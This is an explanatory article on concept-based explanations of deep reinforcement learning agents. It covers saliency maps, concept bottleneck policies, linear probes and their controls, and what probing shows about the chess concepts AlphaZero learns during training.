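# Concept-based explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents in human vocabularies

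## What is a concept-based explanation of a reinforcement learning agent?

A concept-based explanation of a reinforcement learning agent describes what the agent does, or why, using properties that people already have words for. A chess player might learn that a program rates a position highly because the enemy king is exposed. Someone watching a video game agent might learn that it jumped because there was a skull to its left. Deep reinforcement learning agents need such explanations because they choose actions with a neural network, which computes thousands of unnamed intermediate numbers between its input and an action.

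Reinforcement learning is learning to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number the designer has tied to success. The agent's policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps following its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. In the standard formulation, which Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) set out in *LICORICE*, the value of a state is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

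### One decision, explained three ways

Ye and colleagues work with, among others, a small puzzle called DoorKey. The agent, a red triangle, moves around a grid of sixteen cells and has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. In a close variant, described in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent is rewarded only for reaching the green square. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent will reach the goal on its tenth action from now. The current state then has a value of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. Picking up the key brings no immediate reward and is worth doing only because it lets the agent reach the goal later.

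Now suppose the agent turns away from the door and heads for the far corner, where the key is, and a user asks why.

The most literal way to explain an agent's action is to print its network's activations. A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and a layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. For a layer with 64 units, the user would see 64 numbers, such as 0.82, −0.11 and 0.97 (invented here for illustration). Users can't interpret these numbers, even if the layer sits just before the output and the numbers fully determine the action.

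A saliency map is a more popular kind of explanation. Software changes the image a little at a time, for example by blurring one patch, measures how much the network's output changes, and colours each region by the size of the effect. In DoorKey, the key and the door might be highlighted. This shows the user which regions affect the output, but the user still has to work out whether the door matters because it is closed, because it is near, or just because it is yellow.

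The answer in concepts is a sentence: the door is closed and the key is still on the floor in the top left corner.

People who use saliency maps supply the explanation of the agent's behavior themselves and then treat it as a finding. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested a well-known explanation of this kind from Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the area around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the same highlighting should appear around the tunnel when the brick pattern is mirrored and the tunnel moves to the other side, but the pattern changed. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, from 11 papers. Only 3 came with any further experimental evidence.

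Saliency maps and concept scores have also been compared directly in image classification. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study in which 50 online participants had to say whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed under it. Only 52% answered correctly with saliency maps, which is about chance, while participants were almost always right with scores for named concepts. The test favored concepts because the experimenters already knew which two the classifier might be using and could name them, whereas the relevant concepts for an agent outside such an experiment are not known in advance.

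### Concepts, vocabularies and the mismatch

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as a user-specified function that takes the network's input, here a board position, and returns a number. Some concepts are binary, such as "has the bishop pair", which returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others are graded, such as mobility, which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's.

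This definition doesn't refer to the network. Whether a player has the bishop pair depends only on the board, which gives researchers a fixed target to compare the network against. But the definition also reduces a word to a formula. A grandmaster's sense of "king safety" is surely richer than any scoring function, and McGrath and colleagues describe the versions inside chess engines as simplified and easy to compute.

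An explanation's vocabulary is the set of concepts it may use. Someone has to supply these concepts, and experts are one source. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, explain an aircraft-following policy with four terms used by the US Air Force: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. McGrath and colleagues took much of their vocabulary from the source code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation function has parts for concepts such as threats and passed pawns, and wrote another 116 concepts themselves.

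Another option is to ask the users. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) had graduate students play two variants of the box-pushing game Sokoban and describe whatever they thought mattered for particular actions. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for one variant, and seven produced 38 for the other. The researchers kept the 18 and 32 that came up often enough in play, and wrote scripts to generate examples of states where each did and did not hold. DoorKey needs no survey because a script can read the true values from the game's code, but real tasks rarely allow this. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the need for a ready-made vocabulary or labelled data a main limitation of concept methods in reinforcement learning, and proposes showing users typical example states instead.

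This effort is necessary because the user and the agent represent the task in different terms, a problem Sreedharan and colleagues call vocabulary mismatch. Training rewards the network for acting well but not for being easy to describe. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) see little reason to expect that abstractions a system learns on its own will match human ones. They conclude that the system should do the translating, whatever representation it uses internally, because otherwise people would have to learn that representation or both sides would have to exchange raw images and video. Their argument is about who should translate; how far apart the two vocabularies are is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one agent to the next.

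### Why sequences of decisions are harder

Most explanation methods were developed for one-shot classification, where a system assigns a label to a single picture. An agent, however, chooses each action as part of a sequence. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues point out that a method that scores input features can show what influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For example, the DoorKey agent fetches the key to open a door several moves later. A complete account of the current image, in pixels or in concepts, can still miss this reason.

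A user looking at an agent's plan tends to have another plan in mind, called the foil, and wants to know what is wrong with it. For example, the user may ask why the agent goes round by the key instead of walking straight to the door. To answer, a system has to show either that the foil fails at some step or that it has a higher cost than the agent's plan. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that a video of the foil failing is not always enough, because the viewer may see that a move failed without recognising what about the state made it fail.

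### Three approaches

Concept-based explanations were first developed for image classification. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for "striped", they fed a trained network pictures of striped things and random pictures, then fitted a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and they could measure whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead changed the network so that it predicts concepts first. Their model for knee x-rays predicts clinical findings such as bone spurs, then grades the arthritis from those predictions alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is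 an artefact can correct the value and get a new grade. Versions of this idea from 2009 were less accurate than ordinary networks, but Koh and colleagues' models roughly matched a standard network, doing slightly better on the x-rays and slightly worse at identifying birds.

Both ideas have moved into reinforcement learning, where a further approach has joined them. The three differ in what they explain.

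Researchers can explain a trained agent without changing it by looking for human concepts in its network's activations. They typically use a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from those activations. This is the only option for someone who already has a strong agent and wants to know what its network represents.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example of such an agent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented it. Its neural network takes in a position and processes it through shared layers that feed two "heads". The policy head assigns a probability to every move, and the value head estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). A look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the network to explore many continuations. It favours moves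 that the network rates as likely and strong and that the search has not yet tried much, then picks a move according to how often it visited each one. The program is given only the rules, with no human games, and learns by playing against itself, starting with random play. After each game, training adjusts the value head towards the actual result and the policy head towards the moves that the search visited most. The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The same design learned shogi and Go, although the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

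AlphaZero is interesting here because it learned without human games. A network trained on human labels might contain human concepts because people put them there. McGrath and colleagues reason that if AlphaZero has such concepts without being taught them, they will probably turn up elsewhere too. Their study covers only the network, not the search, so it is about something like the program's intuition rather than its calculation.

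A bottleneck policy is designed to be readable. Ye and colleagues write it as π(s) = f(g(s)), where g turns the state s into named concepts and f turns the concepts into an action. Their DoorKey agent chooses its actions using only twelve concepts: the agent's two coordinates and its direction, two coordinates each for the key and the door, whether the door is open, and whether the agent can move right, down, left or up. There is no concept for "carrying the key". When the key is gone from the grid, its position is given as (0, 0), and a user has to know that convention to understand the explanation. A larger limitation is that a bottleneck policy is a new agent, so it cannot explain one that is already deployed.

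Explanations built from concept classifiers, each of which detects one of the user's concepts, describe the task as the agent models it. Sreedharan and colleagues train a set of these classifiers, try out actions in the agent's own simulator or model of the task, and work out which concepts an action requires or which increase the penalty for taking it. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, this produces statements such as "moving left fails when there is a skull on the left". Such statements work very well for answering why the agent did not choose an alternative the user suggests (a foil). But they describe the game, so they would be equally true for any other agent with the same model of it, however that agent's network worked.

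*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the field into post-hoc methods and interpretable models. This puts probes and classifiers in the same group, since both are built after the agent exists. But they are quite different for a user, because only probes are used to make claims about what happens inside the network.

### Four questions to ask of any such explanation

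Even if a probe can predict a concept from a network's activations, the network may not encode it. The bishop pair, for example, is visible in the input, so a probe could find it in activations that merely carry the input forward. McGrath and colleagues therefore compare their probes with probes trained only on the raw input and with probes trained to predict random numbers. A network can also fail to encode a concept. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard bird classifier, the probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for bottleneck models, which had been trained to predict those attributes.

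A network can carry information that never affects its decisions, so finding a concept in an agent does not show that the agent uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that reports "red plumage" for every cardinal when its answer actually depends on the crest. The explanation looks right for every cardinal but gives the wrong reason for the answer. Testing whether a model uses a concept requires changing the concept inside the model and seeing whether the output changes.

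A concept in an explanation may not mean what the user means by the word, because the probe or classifier for it learns from labels that come from a formula, a script or other people. Kambhampati and colleagues think that everyday words are fairly safe, since people mostly agree on them, but that specialised domains may need separate data on how users apply their terms. McGrath and colleagues say it is an open problem, in their own work too, whether a network's representation of a concept matches a person's mental model of it.

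Sreedharan and colleagues test separately whether people prefer an explanation and whether it helps them understand the task. They measure understanding by having people play the game after reading the explanation. The distinction matters because, as they warn, an explanation built from the user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's existing beliefs about the task. People may well like such an explanation best when its errors match their expectations.

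## How do researchers test whether a network encodes a human concept?

Researchers train a probe to predict the concept from the network's activations, then work out how much of the probe's success is due to the network. The second step is harder, since a probe can also succeed if the concept is obvious in the input, if the probe is powerful enough to compute the concept itself, or if it has learned to detect something that usually accompanies the concept.

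### Fitting and scoring a probe

McGrath and colleagues started from 100,000 human chess games. They used scripts to compute the value of every concept in every position and removed duplicate positions. They then fed positions to AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 activations at each of its 20 layers. Without changing the network, they fitted a separate probe for each concept and layer on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions, and scored it on 30,000 other positions.

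The probe is about as simple as a model can be. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: g(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes this sum into the range from 0 to 1, and anything above one half counts as a yes. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

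(1/N) Σₙ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|)

Here cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n, and N is the number of training positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights. It drives most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit chance patterns in the training positions. McGrath and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, by trying a few values on separate validation data.

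For graded concepts, the score is r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)², where c is the concept's value in a position, g is the probe's prediction, c̄ is the concept's average value, and the sums run over the test positions. Suppose mobility is 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four positions, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2, compared with 20 if the probe had predicted the average, 5, every time. So r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

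A probe for a yes-or-no concept needs balanced data, with as many positive as negative positions. Otherwise, if the concept appears in only 2% of positions, the probe could reach 98% accuracy by always predicting no. On balanced data, guessing is right half the time, so McGrath and colleagues rescale the accuracy a to 2a − 1. Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, as with r².

### What to compare the score with

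A score means little until there is something to compare it with. Take the concept "can capture the opponent's queen", with numbers invented for illustration:

| What the probe learns from | Accuracy | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 of the trained network | 92% | 0.84 |
| The raw board | 65% | 0.30 |
| Layer 10 of an untrained network | 68% | 0.36 |
| Layer 10 of the trained network, with arbitrary labels | 61% | 0.22 |

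The probe scores 0.84 on layer 10 and 0.30 on the raw board, so the concept is much easier to read from layer 10. If the raw board had also scored 0.84, the probe would have revealed nothing about the network. The gap alone doesn't prove that the network learned anything in training, because even a network with random weights mixes the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which may happen to help the probe. But the untrained network scores only 0.36, so this effect is small here and most of the gain comes from training.

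The last row tests whether the probe could score well by memorising. A coin flip assigns a label to each combination of squares that the two kings can occupy, and every position gets the label of its combination. These labels have nothing to do with chess, so a probe can only learn them by memorising combinations. It reaches 61% on them, compared with 92% on the real concept, so memorisation is a poor explanation for the 92%.

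McGrath and colleagues used the raw board, random numbers and an untrained network as controls. Their probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere, but this result can't rule out that the probes were too powerful. When each position gets its own random number, nothing a probe learns from the training positions carries over to new ones, so even a very powerful probe would score about zero on the test set. The random-number control can still detect overlap between training and test data.

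The use of arbitrary but learnable labels to test probes comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it appears. They define "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones.

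The control can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suspect that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, which helps the probe memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to this problem.

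In the board game Hex, two players each try to build a chain of pieces across the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed a Hex agent for patterns that players learn, such as the "bridge", two pieces that the opponent can't keep apart. They generated 2,500 boards for each pattern. The boards without the pattern had similar pieces, but the ones that belonged to the pattern were moved to random places. For the control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, ran the scrambled boards through the network and trained new probes to predict whether the original board had the pattern. A scrambled board contains the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex.

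Hewitt and Liang replace the labels to see what the probe can memorise. Lovering and colleagues also call their difference in accuracy "selectivity", but they keep the labels and corrupt the input to see whether the network's processing depends on real Hex patterns. The network never saw such corrupted boards in training, so part of the difference may reflect unfamiliar input.

An agent's states come in sequences, which raises a further problem. Many concepts become more or less common as a game goes on, so a probe can score well by detecting how far the game has progressed instead of the concept itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models, where states from early in a chain of reasoning pass a certain test more often than later ones. Its control shuffles the labels among states at the same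 point in the chain, so that position is the only information that still helps a probe predict them. All 50 of the main probes beat this control. In chess, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among positions with the same move number.

### Why a network cannot add information to its input

Probing can seem pointless from the standpoint of information theory, because no layer can hold more information about a concept than the input does. The mutual information I(C; Z) measures how much knowing the activations Z reduces uncertainty about the concept C. Since the network computes Z from the input X alone, the data-processing inequality gives I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X). For chess concepts, the board completely determines their values, so the input already contains all the information about them.

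Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, follow this argument to the end. As long as no two sentences produce the same activations, they prove, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They also reject the preference for simple probes. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

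I(C; Z) ≥ H(C) − H_q(C | Z)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before the probe sees Z, and H_q(C | Z) is the probe's cross-entropy, which is its average error on a logarithmic scale. A probe with lower error gives a tighter bound, however complicated the probe is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes the structure or the probe has just learned the task, but Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between the two.

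This argument assumes that probing should measure mutual information, which is probably wrong. McGrath and colleagues point out that an encrypted image contains as much information as the original, but people can't see what is in it. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract. McGrath and colleagues adopt one called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a restricted set of functions can extract. Networks can and do increase this quantity. If only linear functions are allowed, it is proportional to the best r² such a function can achieve.

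A higher linear probe score on the network's activations than on the raw input shows that the network has put a fact about the board into a form that a weighted sum can extract. Weighted sums are a sensible standard because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. Information that a linear probe can easily extract is therefore likely to be easy for the rest of the network to extract too, though it may not use it.

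*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how few bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A more complex probe therefore scores better only if it saves more bits on the labels than its own description adds.

### How probes mislead

An overly powerful probe is fairly easy to fix. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their bigger probe from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and its accuracy barely fell. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, mostly didn't help.

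A probe can also have too little power. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one activation for each square, which is active when a queen on that square can be captured. Together these activations fully encode the concept, but an L1 penalty may leave the probe with weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger, so it misses the other cases and its score drops. A poor score for a concept spread across many activations can therefore come from the penalty rather than from the network's failure to encode the concept.

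Linear probes can also miss information that a network stores compactly. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. Throughout training, they probed the network for whether White had a queen. At the 32-number layer, the linear probe improved at first and then got worse, even though the rebuilt board showed the queen at least as well as before. The network rebuilds the board from those 32 numbers alone, so they had to contain the information. A small neural-network probe tracked that information much more faithfully.

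When two concepts are correlated, a probe for one may be detecting the other. For example, if open files nearly always occur with active rooks, a probe for open files may be detecting active rooks. It would still score well on new positions from the same kind of games, so testing it on them wouldn't reveal the error.

The results of these tests depend heavily on the choice of labelled data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same image classifier using two different collections of labelled photographs. A tool that attaches concepts to single neurons gave 60 out of 123 neurons very different labels. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Concept vectors also differed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 between the two vectors for the same concept, where 1 means the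 same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the photographs have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other.

Some researchers recommend labelled data that resembles the data the network trained on. For AlphaZero, that would mean games it played against itself. McGrath and colleagues instead used a fixed set of positions from human games, so that any change in the scores during training would come from the network and not from a change in its games. However, their scores only describe how AlphaZero represents positions that people reach.

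Ramaswamy and colleagues raise two more doubts. First, many of the concepts in their explanations were harder to recognise than what they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but a classifier could learn "bathroom" more easily than any of the five. It seems unlikely that a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets if it recognises toilets less reliably. Second, people struggle with long lists of concepts. In a study with 125 participants, people spotted 72% of the concepts present in a picture when they had 8 to check, but only 57% when they had 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. McGrath and colleagues' chess vocabulary has about 200, which is fine for research but far too many for an explanation.

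### Does a higher score mean a more important concept?

A concept's probe score may not show how important the concept is to the agent's play. Pálsson and Björnsson checked this with Stockfish 15.1, which evaluates positions with a neural network, unlike the older Stockfish 8 that supplied McGrath and colleagues' concepts. For each of six concepts, they trained a separate agent after removing every position where the concept held from the training data. Each agent then played 9,000 games against the regular one. If an agent plays much worse without examples of a concept, the concept is presumably important.

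| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Bishops on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Elo is the standard rating scale in chess, and a player rated 31.6 points below an opponent is expected to score about 45.5% against them. The researchers designed the last concept to be irrelevant, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

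They then trained three kinds of probe on a million positions: linear probes, decision trees and small neural networks. A concept's probe accuracy correlated with its Elo loss at 0.69 for linear probes, 0.68 for trees and 0.73 for neural networks. Bishop pair and knight pair had almost the same probe accuracy, although losing bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as much. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, the control that many researchers recommend, made little difference (the correlations were 0.64 to 0.72). Probing the handicapped agents too gave a stronger correlation. The drop in probe accuracy from the regular agent to the handicapped one correlated with Elo loss at 0.83 to 0.92, again highest for neural networks.

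These correlations rest on just six concepts, and with so few data points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The figures for plain probe accuracy could therefore be due to chance, and we can learn almost nothing from the small differences between types of probe. The bishops and knights are better evidence, because a single clear counterexample is enough to show that concepts with equal scores can differ in importance. The better method also requires retraining the agent once for every concept, which is impractical for most large systems. Pálsson and Björnsson also admit that deleting positions to remove one lesson may remove other useful ones.

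### Labels from Go teachers

The methods so far assume that someone can write a script for the concept. But players of the board game Go often discuss concepts, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative), that nobody has managed to define with a formula. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their labels from written comments on games. They collected 9,524 games with 458,182 comments, which volunteers had written to help weaker players improve. For each of 30 Go terms, they labeled a position positive if its comment contained the term.

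One study probed two Go networks, one trained to imitate human games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning. It scored the probes by ROC AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive position above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Go terms averaged 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for ELF OpenGo. *Pincer*, an attack in the corner, scored 0.91 in both, while "up" scored only 0.56 and 0.58, no doubt because people also use it in its everyday sense. The terms were clearly easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

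Tomlin and colleagues also wrote scripts for four patterns, such as walls and ladders. Probes for these patterns scored far higher, averaging 0.96 and 0.98. They worked best in early layers, while probes for words from the comments worked best in later layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the commentary describes more abstract features of the game.

Labels taken from teachers' comments are noisy, since teachers mention things that didn't happen and leave out what everyone can see. A probe trained on them predicts whether a teacher would mention a ko (a repeating capture), rather than whether there is one. That might be the better target for a tool meant to explain a game to a learner.

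Some of the best scores may also reflect only how far the game has progressed. The three most predictable terms are *pincer*, *joseki* (standard sequences of moves, mostly in the corners early in the game) and *fuseki* (the opening). A probe that only counted stones on the board could do well on all three. Control words don't rule this out, but shuffling labels among positions with the same move number would.

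### Matching formulas to single neurons

Unlike probes, which combine many activations, another approach searches for a description of when a single neuron is active. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) build these descriptions by joining simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17" in blackjack, with AND, OR and NOT. They run 10,000 states through the network and count a neuron as active when its activation is positive. They score each formula by its Jaccard similarity with the neuron, which is the number of states where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is the case. If the neuron is active in 100 states, the formula is true in 100, and 80 states are in both groups, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

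There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search keeps the ten best at each step, combines them into longer ones and stops at five concepts. In a blackjack network, one neuron matched "the sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with a score of 0.92, and its outgoing weights favour sticking over taking another card. Another matched sums from 6 to 10 with a score of 0.79. That formula uses all five permitted concepts, so the neuron may well respond to other low sums that the formula had no room for. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one neuron matched "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground".

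Jiang and colleagues checked this by changing the input so that the formula no longer held. When the player's sum went from 20 to 14, the high-sum neuron's activation fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent took a card instead of sticking. This supports the description of the neuron but is weak evidence that the neuron caused the decision, because any competent player sticks on 20 and many take a card on 14, and changing the sum also changes every other neuron that depends on it. The search also picks the best of a huge number of formulas, some of which would match a neuron fairly well by chance. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how close those chance matches are.

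## Which chess concepts does AlphaZero encode, and when does it learn them?

AlphaZero's network encodes many concepts that chess players use, and most start to appear only about 3% of the way through its training. The evidence comes mainly from a study by McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They released it as a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in PNAS in 2022.

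The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps, slightly longer than the original AlphaZero. At each step, the network learned from 4,096 positions taken from its recent games against itself, and every 1,000 steps the newest version of the network replaced the one playing those games. The researchers saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and used positions from human games to probe all 20 layers at many checkpoints.

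The researchers' vocabulary combined 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function with 116 they wrote themselves. Stockfish's concepts are mostly broad judgements. King safety, for example, depends partly on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how well its pawns shelter it. The researchers' own concepts are mostly plain facts, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. The researchers chose an old version of Stockfish because Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* had already compared its play with AlphaZero's.

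### How to read a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues drew a "what-when-where plot" for each concept. The concept is the "what", the training step is the "when" and the layer is the "where". Every point on the plot is the score of a separate probe. With numbers invented for illustration, part of one might look like this:

| Training step | Layer 0 (the board) | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
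|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 64,000 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The column for layer 10 shows that the network learns the concept mostly between steps 16,000 and 64,000. The bottom row shows where the trained network computes it. The score rises until layer 10 and then stays level, so the later layers add nothing that helps the probe.

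The plot also contains two of the controls from the previous section: the raw board (the layer 0 column) and an untrained network (the step 0 row).

### Which concepts appear, and when

In many of the plots, scores stay low until around step 32,000, by which time the network has processed about 130 million positions, counting repeats. After that, scores rise quickly from layer to layer and usually level off after about layer 10. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from a different random start, the plots matched.

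Stockfish's total score combines all its other concepts into one judgement of who is better and by how much. The probe's r² for this score is very low early in training, rises substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeds 0.75 after ten layers from step 64,000 onwards. A weighted sum of a small share of AlphaZero's activations therefore accounts for over three quarters of the variation in a score that people designed by hand. This is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, because the total score estimates who is winning and AlphaZero's value head is trained to predict who will win, so any strong network needs a similar estimate.

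Concepts about captures and checks are harder to explain away like this. Whether a player can capture the opponent's queen becomes easier to read from the network's activations over the first several layers, because each of the network's operations combines only neighbouring squares. Information about a bishop attacking from the far side of the board therefore takes several layers to reach the queen's square. McGrath and colleagues saw the same process when they broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels. In the first layer, the pattern for diagonal moves covered moves of at most three squares.

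Another of these concepts is a mate threat against the side to move, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn. Detecting one takes some look-ahead, because it depends on the opponent's next move and whether the king could escape. The probe's score is high and rises throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, in addition to the look-ahead done by the tree search. Training encourages this because the policy head learns to predict which moves the search will favor.

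A probe might still do well on mate threats by recognising typical patterns, such as a queen close to a badly defended king. In the journal version, the researchers say only that the network "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. Better evidence of planning has since come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that predicted Leela's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Both studies also included causal tests, which the next section covers.

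Other researchers can't repeat the AlphaZero study exactly because DeepMind has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) approximated it in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* by probing a Leela network with almost the same architecture. They tested 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, including mate threats and doubled pawns, and used random labels as a control. The results were very similar to AlphaZero's, but they couldn't check whether the concepts appeared at the same point in training because Leela's checkpoints don't correspond to AlphaZero's training steps.

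### What happens after layer 10?

Most scores level off halfway through the network, so the second half must be doing something the vocabulary doesn't capture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it either selects moves or computes features outside their set of concepts.

What the later layers compute probably matters a lot for the quality of play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a move choice out of each layer of a 15-layer Leela network and had the resulting players compete. The rating was 351 for the input, 1,082 for layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network, so well over half of the gain came after layer 10. These ratings probably understate the early layers, since training never required them to produce a move directly. Leela's layers also don't correspond one-to-one with AlphaZero's. But if AlphaZero is at all similar, the concepts people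 can name stop developing before much of its strength appears. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* therefore looks for concepts without human labels.

### Concepts that fade or never appear

A few concepts become harder to decode in later layers. In well-trained networks, probe scores for threats, material and imbalance peak in an early layer and then drop sharply. (Imbalance is Stockfish's adjustment for combinations of pieces, such as a bonus for having two bishops instead of a bishop and a knight.) Someone who probed only the last layer might conclude that AlphaZero never computed these concepts.

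McGrath and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may use the information for some further calculation and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. They used only linear probes, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The second shouldn't be ruled out, because a linear probe missed information of this kind in Pálsson and Björnsson's compression experiment.

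AlphaZero's evaluations may also diverge from Stockfish's. During training, its representation of threats first becomes more similar to Stockfish's and then less similar as AlphaZero gets stronger. *Game Changer* had already suggested, based on AlphaZero's play, that it evaluates material imbalances differently. If so, the probe's score falls because the network evaluates imbalances in its own way, not because it lacks an evaluation of them.

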